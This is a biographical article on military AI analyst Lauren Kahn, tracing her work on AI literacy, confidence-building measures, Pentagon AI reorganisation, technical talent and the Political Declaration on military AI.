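# Lauren Kahn's career: Perry World House, the Council on Foreign Relations, the Pentagon and CSET

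## Who is Lauren Kahn, and how did she come to study military AI at Penn?

Lauren Kahn is an American analyst of military artificial intelligence (AI), the software that armed forces use, or hope to use, to interpret drone footage, steer uncrewed ships or advise commanders. She is a senior research analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation within Georgetown University. Much of her published work is about how such software could cause accidents and misjudgements between states.

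She graduated from the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) in 2019 and earned a master's degree there in 2023. By January 2020 she was a research fellow at Perry World House, the university's global policy centre. She then held a fellowship at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US membership organisation and think tank, before taking the post at CSET. From CSET she went to the US Defense Department under an Intergovernmental Personnel Act agreement, which lets university staff work in a federal agency for a fixed time while remaining tied to their employer. Her biographies differ on whether that assignment is over. CSET's *Lauren Kahn*, her official profile, describes it in the present tense, while LLRX, a web journal on law and technology, lists it among her earlier jobs. LLRX is probably right, since the newest dated item on the CSET profile is from November 2024.

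### Student years

Perry World House opened in September 2016, while Kahn was an undergraduate. It brings students and academics together with diplomats, officials and journalists. In its first five years it had 109 undergraduate student fellows and 78 visiting fellows and scholars, according to its anniversary report, *Connect Connecting Connected* (2021). Kahn was one of the student fellows. *Lauren Kahn*, a short Perry World House profile from her final year, gives her major as international relations and her minor as public policy. The effect of science and technology on war was one of several interests it lists, along with economic and foreign policy, security studies, and refugees and asylum seekers.

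Michael Horowitz was probably the biggest influence on Kahn's decision to study military AI. He is a political scientist who studies why some armed forces take up new technology and others fall behind. He joined Penn in 2007 and became director of Perry World House in July 2020. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argued that whether a state adopts an innovation depends largely on how much money and reorganisation it requires. He had also worked in the Pentagon, where he helped draft one of its first directives on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention.

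Horowitz hired many undergraduates as research assistants. Kahn researched precision strike, or "smart bombs", according to Krueger's 2025 profile of Horowitz in the *Pennsylvania Gazette*. She recalled that Horowitz gave his assistants "a lot of flexibility" and that undergraduates seldom get such a chance. She also became a research assistant to Derek Chollet, a foreign policy adviser then visiting Perry World House, and later met him again at the Pentagon.

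### Research fellow

After graduating, she stayed on. The 2020–21 report lists nine staff below the centre's leadership, including two research fellows, Kahn and Julia Ciocca, who became a frequent co-author. CSET credits Kahn with helping to launch the centre's project on emerging technologies and global politics, which Horowitz led. Perry World House's *Emerging Technologies and Global Politics Project* describes research on what makes the public and security elites willing to adopt new technology, on deterrence, on preventing accidental conflict, and on how general-purpose technologies affect economic and military power.

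There is no record of what "helping to launch" the project involved, but its publication list gives some idea of her share in the work. She is named on five of the eleven items, four of them with Horowitz. She also wrote outside the project's main themes. In Defense One, she, Ciocca and their colleague Christian Ruhl called for an American "space czar".

Her first articles dealt with people who must make decisions about AI without understanding it. In January 2020 she and Horowitz published *The AI Literacy Gap Hobbling American Officialdom* in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine. They were answering a call for ideas from the co-chairs of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body authorised by Congress. Washington was trying hard to recruit AI specialists, but Horowitz and Kahn pointed out that generals, congressional staff and senior officials,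 few of them technically trained, would still make most of the decisions about funding and using algorithms. These decision-makers may not know which questions to ask, and may overestimate what a system can do.

The article lists failures that officials should learn to recognise. An adversary can poison the data a system learns from. A "brittle" system can break down outside the conditions it was designed for. Users can fall into automation bias, relying too much on an automated system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Kahn later returned to automation bias at CSET.

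Congress had already told the defense secretary to prepare an AI education strategy for service members. Horowitz and Kahn thought this too narrow, because most policymakers are civilians. They suggested war games, training in cognitive bias, a basic "coding 101" and university courses for executives, and they wanted at least one person with AI expertise on every senior leader's staff. One of their models was a program that CSET, Kahn's future employer, ran for congressional staff. Horowitz and Kahn made a stronger case for the problem than for their solutions. They offered no evidence that a short course changes an official's later decisions, and they acknowledged that military education had problems of its own.

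Governments can misread a rival's systems as well as their own, a problem Kahn addressed in the introduction to a set of essays from Perry World House's 2019 colloquium, published in the *Texas National Security Review*. In *Policy Roundtable*, Horowitz, Kahn and Ruhl argued that some of AI's biggest effects on international security would come from misplaced trust in algorithms, even without superintelligence or "killer robots". Overconfident operators may not notice when a machine raises a false alarm or fails to raise a real one, and overconfident governments may use machine learning in situations too complex for it.

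A state could also exaggerate its AI capabilities, for instance by using hidden human operators to make a machine look cleverer than it is. Nearly 88 per cent of the colloquium's participants thought an arms race in military AI was at least somewhat likely within 15 years. Horowitz, Kahn and Ruhl doubted that "arms race" was the right term, but they took the belief seriously because a government that thinks it is racing may put speed ahead of safety.

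### Confidence-building measures

If the danger lies in misreading, rivals might reduce it without giving up the technology. Kahn and Horowitz proposed confidence-building measures. These are arrangements between states, such as sharing information or agreeing on rules for encounters, that aim to lower the risk of accidental or unintended conflict. *AI international security* (2023), a report from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls such measures flexible tools and includes verification and military constraints among the forms they have taken.

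The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement shows how one works. In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships bumped into one another, and ships and aircraft on both sides made threatening movements. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and the two governments signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. The agreement, as summarised by the Federation of American Scientists, required surveillance ships to keep a safe distance from the vessels they were watching, and ships manoeuvring near one another to use accepted international signals. It banned both sides from simulating attacks on the other's ships or aircraft. Each navy would generally give three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés would pass on information about incidents, and the two sides would meet every year to review the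 agreement.

None of this limited the size or weapons of either fleet. John Lehman, the US navy secretary, said in 1985 that the frequency of incidents was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. He was not a neutral judge, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the agreement's effect from other changes in US-Soviet relations. Still, both sides found the meetings worth continuing after the Soviet Union collapsed. U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* records one in Moscow in June 2016.

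Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) argued, with qualifications, that something similar could work for AI in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the autumn issue of the journal *Orbis*. They began with the implicit rules of warfare, the unwritten expectations that help states interpret each other's moves. New military technology can change those rules, and states find it difficult to be certain how until they have fought with it. Horowitz and colleagues used historical analogies to illustrate this difficulty.

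Suppose one navy sends an autonomous vessel close to another's warship. The first navy may regard the approach as routine while the second takes it for the start of an attack, and neither has past encounters to go by. Horowitz and colleagues argue that such uncertainty can itself undermine international stability. They propose dialogue as a partial substitute for experience. By exchanging information about military AI, governments might learn what it changes before they face a crisis.

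Horowitz and colleagues analysed the conditions that had led to the early Cold War measures and concluded that such measures would probably fail today unless states adapted them. A later encounter between a Russian fighter and an American drone shows one reason. The fighter dumped fuel and flew in front of the drone, which would have violated the Incidents at Sea agreement if the American aircraft had been crewed, according to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*. Rules written for crewed aircraft cover a smaller share of military aircraft as forces buy more uncrewed ones.

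New wording could close that gap. Verification is harder. A captain can see how close another ship has come, but an outsider cannot easily tell how a weapon's software reaches its decisions or how thoroughly it has been tested. A government could promise restraint and cheat, or refuse to talk for fear of revealing a weakness. Kahn and her co-authors had accepted in the *Texas National Security Review* that AI capabilities are difficult to verify. They recommended that intelligence agencies treat rivals' claims with scepticism and that states learn to spot inflated ones. That advice requires no cooperation from the rival, but it does nothing to persuade the rival to negotiate.

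The 1972 agreement suggests a better reply on verification. It regulated conduct that both navies could observe, not what was inside their ships. States could likewise agree on how an autonomous vessel should behave near a foreign warship without inspecting the vessel's code. The argument is weaker on participation. Moscow took more than two and a half years to accept the American invitation, and by then both navies had collisions and near misses to worry about. The *Orbis* argument assumes that states still lack comparable experience with AI, so talks would be most useful when rivals may see little reason to hold them.

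Accidents could supply the reason, but they could also do lasting damage first. Ciocca and Kahn considered that risk in *When AI is in control, who's to blame for military accidents?*, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published on 1 October 2020. Leaders often attribute a military accident to human error, after which relations stabilise and both sides move on. According to Perry World House's summary, Ciocca and Kahn warn that accidents may not resolve so neatly once machines make more of the decisions. One reason is that a software fault, unlike a pilot's mistake, may be present in every aircraft that runs the software.

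On 12 January 2021, eight days before Joe Biden's inauguration, Horowitz and Kahn made their case to the incoming administration in *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI* (2021), also in the *Bulletin*. They cited the 1972 agreement and the article on accidents. They argued that Biden could foster international cooperation to reduce the risk of inadvertent conflict while still pursuing American leadership in military AI. Readers who regarded cooperation as a concession to China or Russia could accept this version of the proposal, because it did not require the United States to give up any weapons. Horowitz later told Krueger that an article he had written at Perry World House with a former Penn undergraduate was one source of the 2023 US-led Political Declaration on military AI. Krueger's profile does not identify the article or its co-author, though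 Kahn fits the description.

### Forecasting

Kahn also worked at Penn on the broader question of how governments estimate what will happen next. With Ciocca, Horowitz and Ruhl, she wrote *Keeping Score*, a white paper on geopolitical forecasting that Perry World House's annual report dates to January 2021. Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues (2021) published a shorter version, *How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future*, that May in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security.

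They complained that intelligence analysts rely on words such as "unlikely", which can describe both a 1 per cent chance and a 2 per cent chance, although the second is twice as likely. In 1961, for example, the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a 30 per cent chance of success. The report to President Kennedy called this "a fair chance", and Kennedy took it as encouragement.

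Ciocca and colleagues wanted forecasters to state numerical probabilities and agencies to track each forecaster's accuracy. One measure of accuracy is the Brier score. In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over many questions. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 30 per cent chance to an event that never happens scores 0.09 on that question, while someone who gives it 90 per cent scores 0.81. Agencies would then combine many people's forecasts, because the combination tends to be more accurate than any one analyst's forecast.

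The proposal had experimental support. In a programme funded by the US intelligence community's research agency, a group of elite forecasters using only public sources outperformed intelligence analysts on the same questions. Those forecasters were highly motivated and trained in probabilistic reasoning, so the result is weaker evidence of what an ordinary crowd could do. The article discloses that Horowitz had been an investigator on one of the programme's projects.

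Nearly all the government's forecasting programmes had nevertheless ended during Donald Trump's first term. Some had run their course. Others had lost support, which Ciocca and colleagues blamed on poor communication with policymakers and resistance from officials who feared for their careers or for the standing of subject experts. They recommended a new platform inside the intelligence community, with classified and unclassified versions. It would use polls, which ask people directly for probabilities, instead of markets, in which people trade on outcomes.

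The National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range assessments for US leaders, later began to develop a crowdsourced forecasting platform. Perry World House published a roadmap for it by Ciocca, Horowitz and Jared Rosen; Kahn was not an author. The timing suggests that *Keeping Score* may have prompted the council's decision, but the centre does not say so in its account. Lawfare's editor still placed Kahn at Perry World House on 9 May 2021, so she probably moved to CFR after that date.

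## What did she do at the Council on Foreign Relations?

Kahn joined CFR as a research fellow in the summer of 2021. CFR had created the position earlier that year to support young analysts. CFR's announcement, *CFR to Welcome New Fellows on China, India, and Defense Policy*, gives her starting date as 2 August. It shows no year, but only 2021 fits, because she was still at Perry World House that May and CFR was publishing her work by the following February. The announcement also introduced two senior fellows, the Pulitzer Prize-winning journalist Ian Johnson and the Boston University professor Manjari Chatterjee Miller, while Kahn had a bachelor's degree and about two years' experience as a researcher.

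She worked in two CFR programmes, National Security and Defense and Digital and Cyberspace Policy, according to CSET. She studied defense innovation (how armed forces develop, buy and adopt new technology and new ways of fighting) and how emerging technologies, especially AI, affect international security. Horowitz was also a CFR fellow, and they kept writing together. Kahn had written mainly about how people and governments misjudge AI while at Penn, and at CFR she also began to ask why the Pentagon found it so hard to adopt AI.

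### Preventing accidental conflict

In October 2021 Horowitz and Kahn published *Leading in Artificial Intelligence through Confidence Building Measures* in *The Washington Quarterly*, a foreign policy journal. They returned to the subject of their *Orbis* and *Bulletin* articles and discussed the risks of accidents, inadvertent escalation and unintentional conflict. An accident happens when an AI system malfunctions. Inadvertent escalation happens when leaders or operators worsen a tense situation by using a system inappropriately. Unintentional conflict can follow when uncertainty about how an algorithm will behave makes it harder for states to signal their intentions to an adversary.

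These problems need different remedies. Better testing can reduce malfunctions, but it will not stop a commander from giving a reliable system a task it wasn't designed for. An agreement to keep people involved in early-warning systems, which detect incoming missiles, would guard against one dangerous misuse. Dialogue and shared norms help with signalling. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, lists dialogue, norm-building and agreements on early warning as areas where even the United States and China might share an interest.

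In the *Bulletin* that January, Horowitz and Kahn had presented such cooperation as compatible with American leadership in military AI. The country that drafts a rule first can also make sure the rule is acceptable to its own forces. Rivals know this, however, and China or Russia might see an American draft as an attempt to preserve the US lead.

A mistake would do the most harm where nuclear weapons are involved. *AI and International Stability* (2021), which Horowitz wrote with Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, identified nuclear operations as one of the areas where AI carried particular risks. In *Mending the "Broken Arrow"* (2022), Kahn discussed confidence-building measures for nuclear operations. "Broken arrow" is the US military's term for an accident involving a nuclear weapon, and she notes that there have been hundreds. In November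 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Their agreement shows that rivals can accept a measure of this kind, but there is no evidence that Kahn's article influenced it.

Kahn made her most specific proposal in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, published in June 2023 in CFR's magazine, *Foreign Affairs*. She called for an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the US-Soviet naval agreement of 1972 (Kahn, 2023). Existing military procedures assume that a human makes life-and-death decisions, on the spot or at least in real time. If an autonomous system causes an accident, states have no established protocol for determining who is responsible or for defusing a confrontation. The agreement would provide one, along with basic rules for encounters and for transparency.

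Kahn thought the moment was right because AI had become useful enough for armed forces to want it, but the form of future systems was still uncertain and so could be influenced. She also saw momentum elsewhere, as AI companies seemed willing to regulate themselves to some extent and the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, was working on model rules for uncrewed aircraft.

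The civilian examples are weak support, since an airline regulator does not have to persuade an air force to reveal how its drones behave. A government that cannot tell who will gain from a new weapon may also be more willing to accept limits on it, or may refuse them because it could need the weapon later. Governments have not yet taken up the idea, and the 2026 article in the *Texas National Security Review* still mentions the agreement only as a possibility. The same article reports that sixty countries have endorsed the Political Declaration, which sets out shared norms but is not binding.

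### The Pentagon's AI offices

Kahn and Horowitz wrote two articles for CFR about a reorganisation inside the Defense Department. The earlier one, *Two Cheers for the Department of Defense's New Data and Artificial Intelligence Leadership Initiative*, dates from 2021, when the department was considering putting several offices under a single chief data and AI officer. Defense One also ran the article.

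The best known of these offices was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the Pentagon had set up in 2018 to help the armed forces adopt AI. The Chief Data Officer managed data across the department. The Defense Digital Service brought in technologists, often from private companies and for short terms, to work on problems such as detecting drones and finding security flaws.

Horowitz and Kahn thought that the division between data and AI was holding both back. Preparing and managing data takes more time than any other part of developing an algorithm, and much of the Pentagon's data was unlabelled, full of errors or available only to the office that had collected it. They cited the data company Govini, which had counted at least 15 separate institutions within the department investing in AI, each with its own processes, data and code. Govini counted broadly, including programmes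 that used AI only during development, so the figure may exaggerate the disorder, but it does support their complaint that nobody was coordinating the work.

They withheld full praise because a new title would not give its holder any power. The armed services could still refuse to share databases not designed for sharing, and the new officer would need strong support from the deputy secretary of defense to overrule them. They also worried about staffing, since an office without enough technical knowledge might promise more than AI could deliver, and one without policy knowledge might work on the wrong problems.

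By March 2022 the Pentagon had created the office of the Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO), and the departing data chief, David Spirk, had made clear that the office would replace the JAIC altogether. In *Why DoD's New Approach to Data and Artificial Intelligence Should Enhance National Defense*, Horowitz and Kahn argued that the JAIC had largely done its job, because the services now accepted that AI mattered and were investing in it themselves. They therefore did not see the change as a sign that Washington was losing interest in AI. They also thought the JAIC had tried to do too much. It advised the department, funded research and built tools, but it had no authority to make the services adopt anything.

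In their 2021 article, they noted that research on military and business innovation favours separate units for new technologies, which was the reason for having a JAIC. But in their 2022 article, they supported dissolving it into a larger office. They reconciled the two positions by treating organisations as experiments, in which a separate unit can put a technology on the agenda and a combined one can then spread it. They also acknowledged the danger that if future leaders cared less about AI, there would be no independent centre to defend it, perhaps just as the technology became more useful.

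They wrote that to succeed, the new office would have to build close relationships with the services and the combatant commands, which direct operations around the world, and coordinate with research bodies such as the Defense Innovation Unit. The Pentagon had made its decision before the March article appeared, so the article could not have influenced it. Three days after the article came out, Edwards (2022) reported on it in *CFR's Michael Horowitz, Lauren Kahn* for Executive Gov, a trade publication. An analyst from the RAND Corporation praised Kahn's work on the JAIC at a CFR event that June.

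After the merger, the CDAO developed a single data, analytics and AI strategy, which the department released in November 2023. According to Joint Base San Antonio, it replaced the 2018 AI strategy and the 2020 data strategy. Horowitz and Kahn had hoped the new office would make a single plan for data and AI possible.

Adoption has been harder. Radha Iyengar Plumb, who had run the CDAO, and Horowitz later returned to the problem in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* In August 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) still listed cultural inertia, bureaucratic processes and difficulty integrating systems among the obstacles, even though the White House wanted the armed forces to "aggressively adopt" AI. The reorganisation clearly did not remove the bureaucratic resistance that Horowitz and Kahn had warned about, but it may still have helped, since nobody can say how the Pentagon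 would have fared with an independent JAIC.

### Technical talent

On 23 February 2022, CFR published Kahn's article *How DoD Can Remedy the Talent Deficit Harming U.S. Technological Competitiveness*, about the Pentagon's need for people who could build and judge AI systems. Kahn started from the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had called the shortage of digital experts a greater obstacle than any lack of money or technology. She cited a survey of 254 people with AI doctorates from American universities. Of these, 76 per cent worked in universities or the private sector, and only 31 per cent would consider a government job.

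Kahn argued that the Pentagon did not need to match private salaries to address its shortage of AI researchers, because they care about doing advanced work and getting credit for it. Universities and technology companies attract them by publishing papers and releasing software that anyone can use. A researcher who spends two years at the Pentagon may leave with no work they can show a future employer.

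She therefore wanted the department to work more like a research institution. It could publish some of its unclassified work, set up groups to discuss new papers, and give staff time for outside projects, as Google did by letting employees spend 20 per cent of their time on projects they chose. She also backed the commission's larger proposals for a digital corps in each department and a national reserve of technologists. Two or three years in government would then help a career instead of interrupting it. The Defense Digital Service already had most of its experts on two-year appointments.

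These ideas would cost little, and the department could try most of them without new legislation, but the evidence for them is limited. Kahn showed that successful employers of AI researchers publish a great deal. She did not show that publishing would bring researchers to the Pentagon. The survey can also support a different conclusion. If nearly a third of people with AI doctorates would consider working in government, the Pentagon may lose many of them to slow hiring before its research reputation matters.

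At CFR's *Young Professionals Briefing Series* on 29 June 2022, an analyst from the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, said that friends were giving up on government jobs because of the application process, security clearances and better pay elsewhere. Kahn agreed that these were real barriers, then returned to the difficulty of building a portfolio out of classified work. Publishing unclassified research would do little to help someone whose best work is classified.

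Later evidence supports her account of the problem. The study described in CSET's *Summary of The Race for U.S. Technical Talent* used LinkedIn data to follow technical workers between industries and cities, and largely confirmed that the Pentagon and its contractors struggle to attract them. Automation Alley's *To Get Better at AI, Get Better at Finding AI Talent* (2025) adds a difficulty that Kahn's article did not address, which is that the services had no common goals for AI talent and no way of knowing whether they had enough people with the right skills. The Pentagon may already have employed some of the experts it wanted without having identified them.

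### Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine the day after Kahn's article on talent appeared. The war gave her examples of technologies she had previously had to describe in the abstract. She told the June briefing that people find AI's military uses hard to imagine because AI is more like electricity than a missile that one can point to. From Ukraine, she could cite software that interpreted live battlefield data, and faked videos that made propaganda more convincing when combined with cyberattacks.

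Kahn was equally interested in older equipment. Drones and loitering munitions, which are missiles that can wait in the air until an operator finds a target, had existed for years, but they were maturing as soldiers used them more widely and for new purposes. On this view, a weapon's eventual importance depends on what its users learn to do with it. She warned the same audience that no technology was a "silver bullet".

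Kahn developed the argument in a late August 2022 *Foreign Affairs* article, which Hot Air's *How Ukraine is remaking war* (2022) quotes at length. She accepted the usual explanations for Ukraine's unexpected success, among them Russia's poor logistics and low morale, Western support and Ukrainian determination. She also credited Ukraine's technical skill, such as converting commercial drones to destroy troops and equipment. Modern tools had also let civilians and private companies join the fighting, a trend she called the "democratization of military power", as Democracy Digest noted. She expected this trend to change how other countries fight.

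Six months of one war was too little evidence to tell how much each of these causes had contributed. Ukrainian civilians also had an unusually strong reason to help, because their country was defending its own territory. A country fighting far from home might have the same drones but far fewer volunteers.

At the briefing, Kahn was optimistic about the Pentagon's safeguards. The Pentagon had adopted ethical principles for AI and was reviewing its ten-year-old policy on autonomous weapons, and she thought the slow pace of defense innovation gave it time to prepare. That view is hard to square with her other work, which treats slowness as a problem. She also argued that safety and military usefulness often coincide, because an army does not want a biased or unreliable system either. This argument holds for defects that testing can reveal, but less well when testing delays a weapon that soldiers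 need. She returned to the pace of American adoption in *Risky Incrementalism*, a 2023 study for the Defense AI Observatory at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg.

### Computer science and departure

While at CFR, Kahn also studied for a master's degree in computer and information technology at Penn, which she completed in 2023. She told the briefing that she was "a liberal arts person at heart" but ought to understand the technologies she wrote about, and that the course was already informing her work. She also said she would love to work in government next, to see what was actually happening there.

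The date she left CFR is uncertain. She was still a fellow on 6 June 2023, when *Foreign Affairs* published her proposal for an incidents agreement, and she had moved to CSET by November 2024, when it published her work on automation bias. She has since written for CFR's website while at CSET.

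## What was her work in the Defense Department?

Kahn had wanted to work in government, and she was able to do so while keeping her job at CSET. She was assigned to the Office of Force Development and Emerging Capabilities, a Pentagon policy office whose first head was Horowitz. The office worked on reducing the risks of military AI and getting the Pentagon to adopt it, the two subjects she had written about most.

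### The personnel agreement

Congress created this kind of assignment in the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. Federal agencies can use it to fill gaps in critical skills, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment, explains the rules in its guide, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*.

The agency and the university sign a written agreement, and the employee must consent to it. An assignment can be full-time or part-time and last up to two years, and the agency can extend it for two more if both organisations benefit. The two organisations negotiate who pays, and OPM advises that whichever benefits more should pay the larger share. CSET and the Pentagon do not appear to have published how they divided the cost of Kahn's assignment.

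The agreement should guarantee that the employee can return to their old job, or one with comparable pay, duties and seniority, when the assignment ends. The employee must remain employed by the university throughout, because the assignment ends immediately if that employment does. Kahn therefore remained a CSET analyst throughout her time at the Pentagon, so a CSET title on one of her articles does not show that she had left government.

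People on assignment must follow federal ethics laws, including the ban on disclosing confidential information. They may lead projects and assign work, but they may not rate federal employees' performance. OPM also tells agencies not to offer them permanent posts, so the programme is a poor route to a federal career.

A guaranteed job afterwards solves part of the career problem that Kahn described in her 2022 article on technical talent, but it doesn't make it easier to show an employer what one did. Kahn's own Pentagon work is an example, since the public account gives only two versions of her job title and one sentence about her duties.

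### The office

The office is part of the Pentagon's policy organisation, run by the under secretary of defense for policy. Colin Kahl, who held that post under Biden, told Krueger that the department had lacked a policy office for technologies such as AI, quantum computing and hypersonic weapons. He hired Horowitz to lead a new one, the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. Perry World House (2022) announced on 7 April 2022 that Horowitz, its director, was leaving. In July 2023 the department merged the new office with the Force Development Office. Horowitz took charge of the combined office as a deputy assistant secretary, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapons policymaker departs for academia*.

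Force development means working out what the armed forces will need and getting it into the budget. Every year the office prepares the Defense Planning Guidance, the secretary's instructions to the department on what to plan for. It then represents the under secretary in the annual budget review, where it can recommend moving money, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Force Development and Emerging Capabilities*.

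The other half of the office wrote policy on AI, autonomy and biotechnology, and represented the department in discussions with other agencies and foreign governments. The Chief Digital and AI Officer, whose creation Kahn had welcomed at CFR, was responsible for spreading data and AI tools inside the department. Horowitz's office worked on the policies governing such tools and on their place in defence strategy.

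*Force Development and Emerging Capabilities*, a 2024 U.S. Department of Defense briefing by the office's principal director, Krishnan Aiyer, lists among the office's aims developing approaches that would "reduce the risk of inadvertent conflict and arms races". That could also describe the aim of Kahn's articles with Horowitz. According to the briefing, the office also supported Replicator, a programme to field large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems, and managed the department's part in AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

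### Duties and title

According to her biography at LLRX, Kahn had two main duties. She worked with partners outside the department on national and international policies and norms for AI and autonomy, and inside it she worked on turning strategy into budget and programme decisions. The description is plausible because these duties match the two halves of the merged office. However, authors usually supply such biographies themselves, and this one does not name a policy, negotiation or budget decision that she influenced.

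The budget work is the bigger departure from her earlier career. A strategy might call for many uncrewed vessels, for example, while a service's spending plan funds very few. Someone has to find the mismatch and argue for a change before the president's budget goes to Congress. At CFR, Kahn had written about the Pentagon's slowness without having to decide what it should give up to pay for something new.

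Her title is uncertain. CSET calls her a "Policy Analyst" on its staff page, while LLRX calls her a "Policy Advisor". She may have changed roles, or one biography may be imprecise. "Policy Analyst" is the safer choice because CSET used it when describing the job as current.

### When was she there?

Neither CSET nor the Pentagon appears to have published the assignment's dates. She probably started in 2024 and finished between mid-2025 and spring 2026.

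Kahn's Pentagon assignment could not have started before September 2023, because OPM requires 90 days in a career position with the home employer before an assignment, and she was still at CFR on 6 June 2023. On 21 January 2024 Lawfare published her *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, which CSET promoted as the work of its own analyst. This suggests that she had not yet gone to the Pentagon, but the evidence is weak because she kept her CSET post throughout the assignment.

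Her memories of Derek Chollet, whom she had assisted as a student, are firmer evidence of when she worked at the Pentagon. Chollet worked at the State Department until July 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Derek Chollet*, and then became chief of staff to Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary. Kahn told Krueger that she would "go and catch up with him in the Pentagon building", which surprised colleagues, who wondered how she knew him. Austin left office in January 2025, so she must have been working there at some point in the six months before that.

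Kahn may have overlapped with Horowitz at the Pentagon, but nobody has confirmed it. He left in August 2024 and returned to Perry World House on the 14th, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Perry World House director returns to Penn following U.S. Department of Defense* (2024). Krueger's wording suggests that Kahn was already at the Pentagon when Chollet arrived, which would mean an overlap of at least a few weeks. But Krueger was writing a profile of Horowitz and quoted Kahn only as his former student. If Kahn had also worked for him in government, Krueger would have had good reason to mention it.

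The evidence for the end date is similarly indirect. Krueger's profile described the assignment as current in spring 2025, but its wording is almost the same as that of CSET's staff page and may have come from there, so it is not clearly independent confirmation. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025), published on 27 June 2025, included a notice that the views expressed were not those of the Defense Department. Horowitz had left the department ten months earlier, so Kahn is the likelier reason for the notice, although former officials sometimes use such notices too. On 25 June, CSET, her employer, had promoted another article by the two in *Fixing the Pentagon's Broken Innovation Pipeline* (2025) without mentioning the assignment.

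Kahn had probably left the Pentagon by May 2026. LLRX listed her job there in the past tense that year, and in May CSET's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) publicised her comments to a reporter about the department's use of AI in classified work. A serving Pentagon official would be unlikely to comment on that subject as an outside expert.

### What the Political Declaration asks of states

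The best evidence that Kahn's research reached policy concerns the Political Declaration. The State Department released its first version on 16 February 2023, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reported. The Pentagon's revised directive on autonomous weapons, in which Horowitz also played a major part, came out early that year too. Kahn was still at CFR and had not yet entered government, so she cannot have worked on either document as a Pentagon official.

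By November 2023 the United States had a revised text with ten measures, which AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) reproduces. States should take steps, such as legal reviews, to make sure they use military AI lawfully. Senior officials should oversee systems whose failure would have serious consequences. Each system should have an explicit, well-defined use, and forces should test it throughout its life. They should be able to respond if a system behaves in unintended ways, for instance by switching it off. People who use these systems, or approve their use, need enough training to understand their limits and reduce the risk of automation bias.

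States that endorse the declaration also promise to announce their commitment, release "appropriate information" about how they are carrying it out, and continue discussions with one another. The declaration is not legally binding. Thirty-two states had endorsed it by 1 November 2023, and 58 had done so a year later, not including China or Russia.

Parts of the declaration closely resemble what Horowitz and Kahn had proposed. In their 2020 article on AI literacy, they warned of automation bias and of systems that fail outside the conditions they were designed for, and the declaration includes measures against both. The promises to share information and keep talking are a mild form of the confidence-building measures in their *Orbis* and *Bulletin* articles. The endorsing states have acted on the promise to talk. Their first meeting, in March 2024, drew 161 participants from 60 countries and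 produced plans for three working groups, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

The declaration's ten measures, however, cover only how a state manages its own AI. They include no rules for an autonomous vessel that meets a foreign warship, no advance notice of dangerous manoeuvres and no channel for discussing an incident. The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, which Horowitz and Kahn had used as a model, had comparable provisions for all three. In June 2023, four months after the declaration's first version, Kahn proposed an Autonomous Incidents Agreement that went beyond what the declaration provided.

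The declaration also provides limited transparency. It says that a state's "relevant defense personnel" should be able to audit how the state develops military AI. Steene and Jenks (2023) write in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that this does not require a state to let outsiders audit it. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, had helped develop the declaration. A rival would therefore learn only what the endorsing state chose to release, and the rivals that most worried Horowitz and Kahn have not endorsed the declaration. It may make members' systems safer, but it does much less to help hostile states interpret each other's moves.

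### Did her research influence it?

Horowitz has twice traced the declaration partly to an article he co-wrote at Penn, once in his remark to Krueger about a former undergraduate. In an earlier interview, *Perry World House Q&A* (Horowitz, 2024), he described his co-author as "a Perry World House research fellow and Penn alum" and said the article came out of a workshop there. He did not name his co-author either time.

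He very probably meant Kahn, who fits both descriptions and wrote with him there on confidence-building measures. It is less clear which article he meant. The January 2021 *Bulletin* article best fits his description of the authorship, since he and Kahn were its only authors and she was a fellow at the time. The *Orbis* article set out the idea earlier but had a third author, Casey Mahoney. Their introduction in the *Texas National Security Review* came out of a two-day Perry World House colloquium, but Christian Ruhl was also an author and its main subject was misplaced trust in algorithms. Which article he meant matters little for judging Kahn's influence, because the *Orbis* and *Bulletin* articles make much the same proposal.

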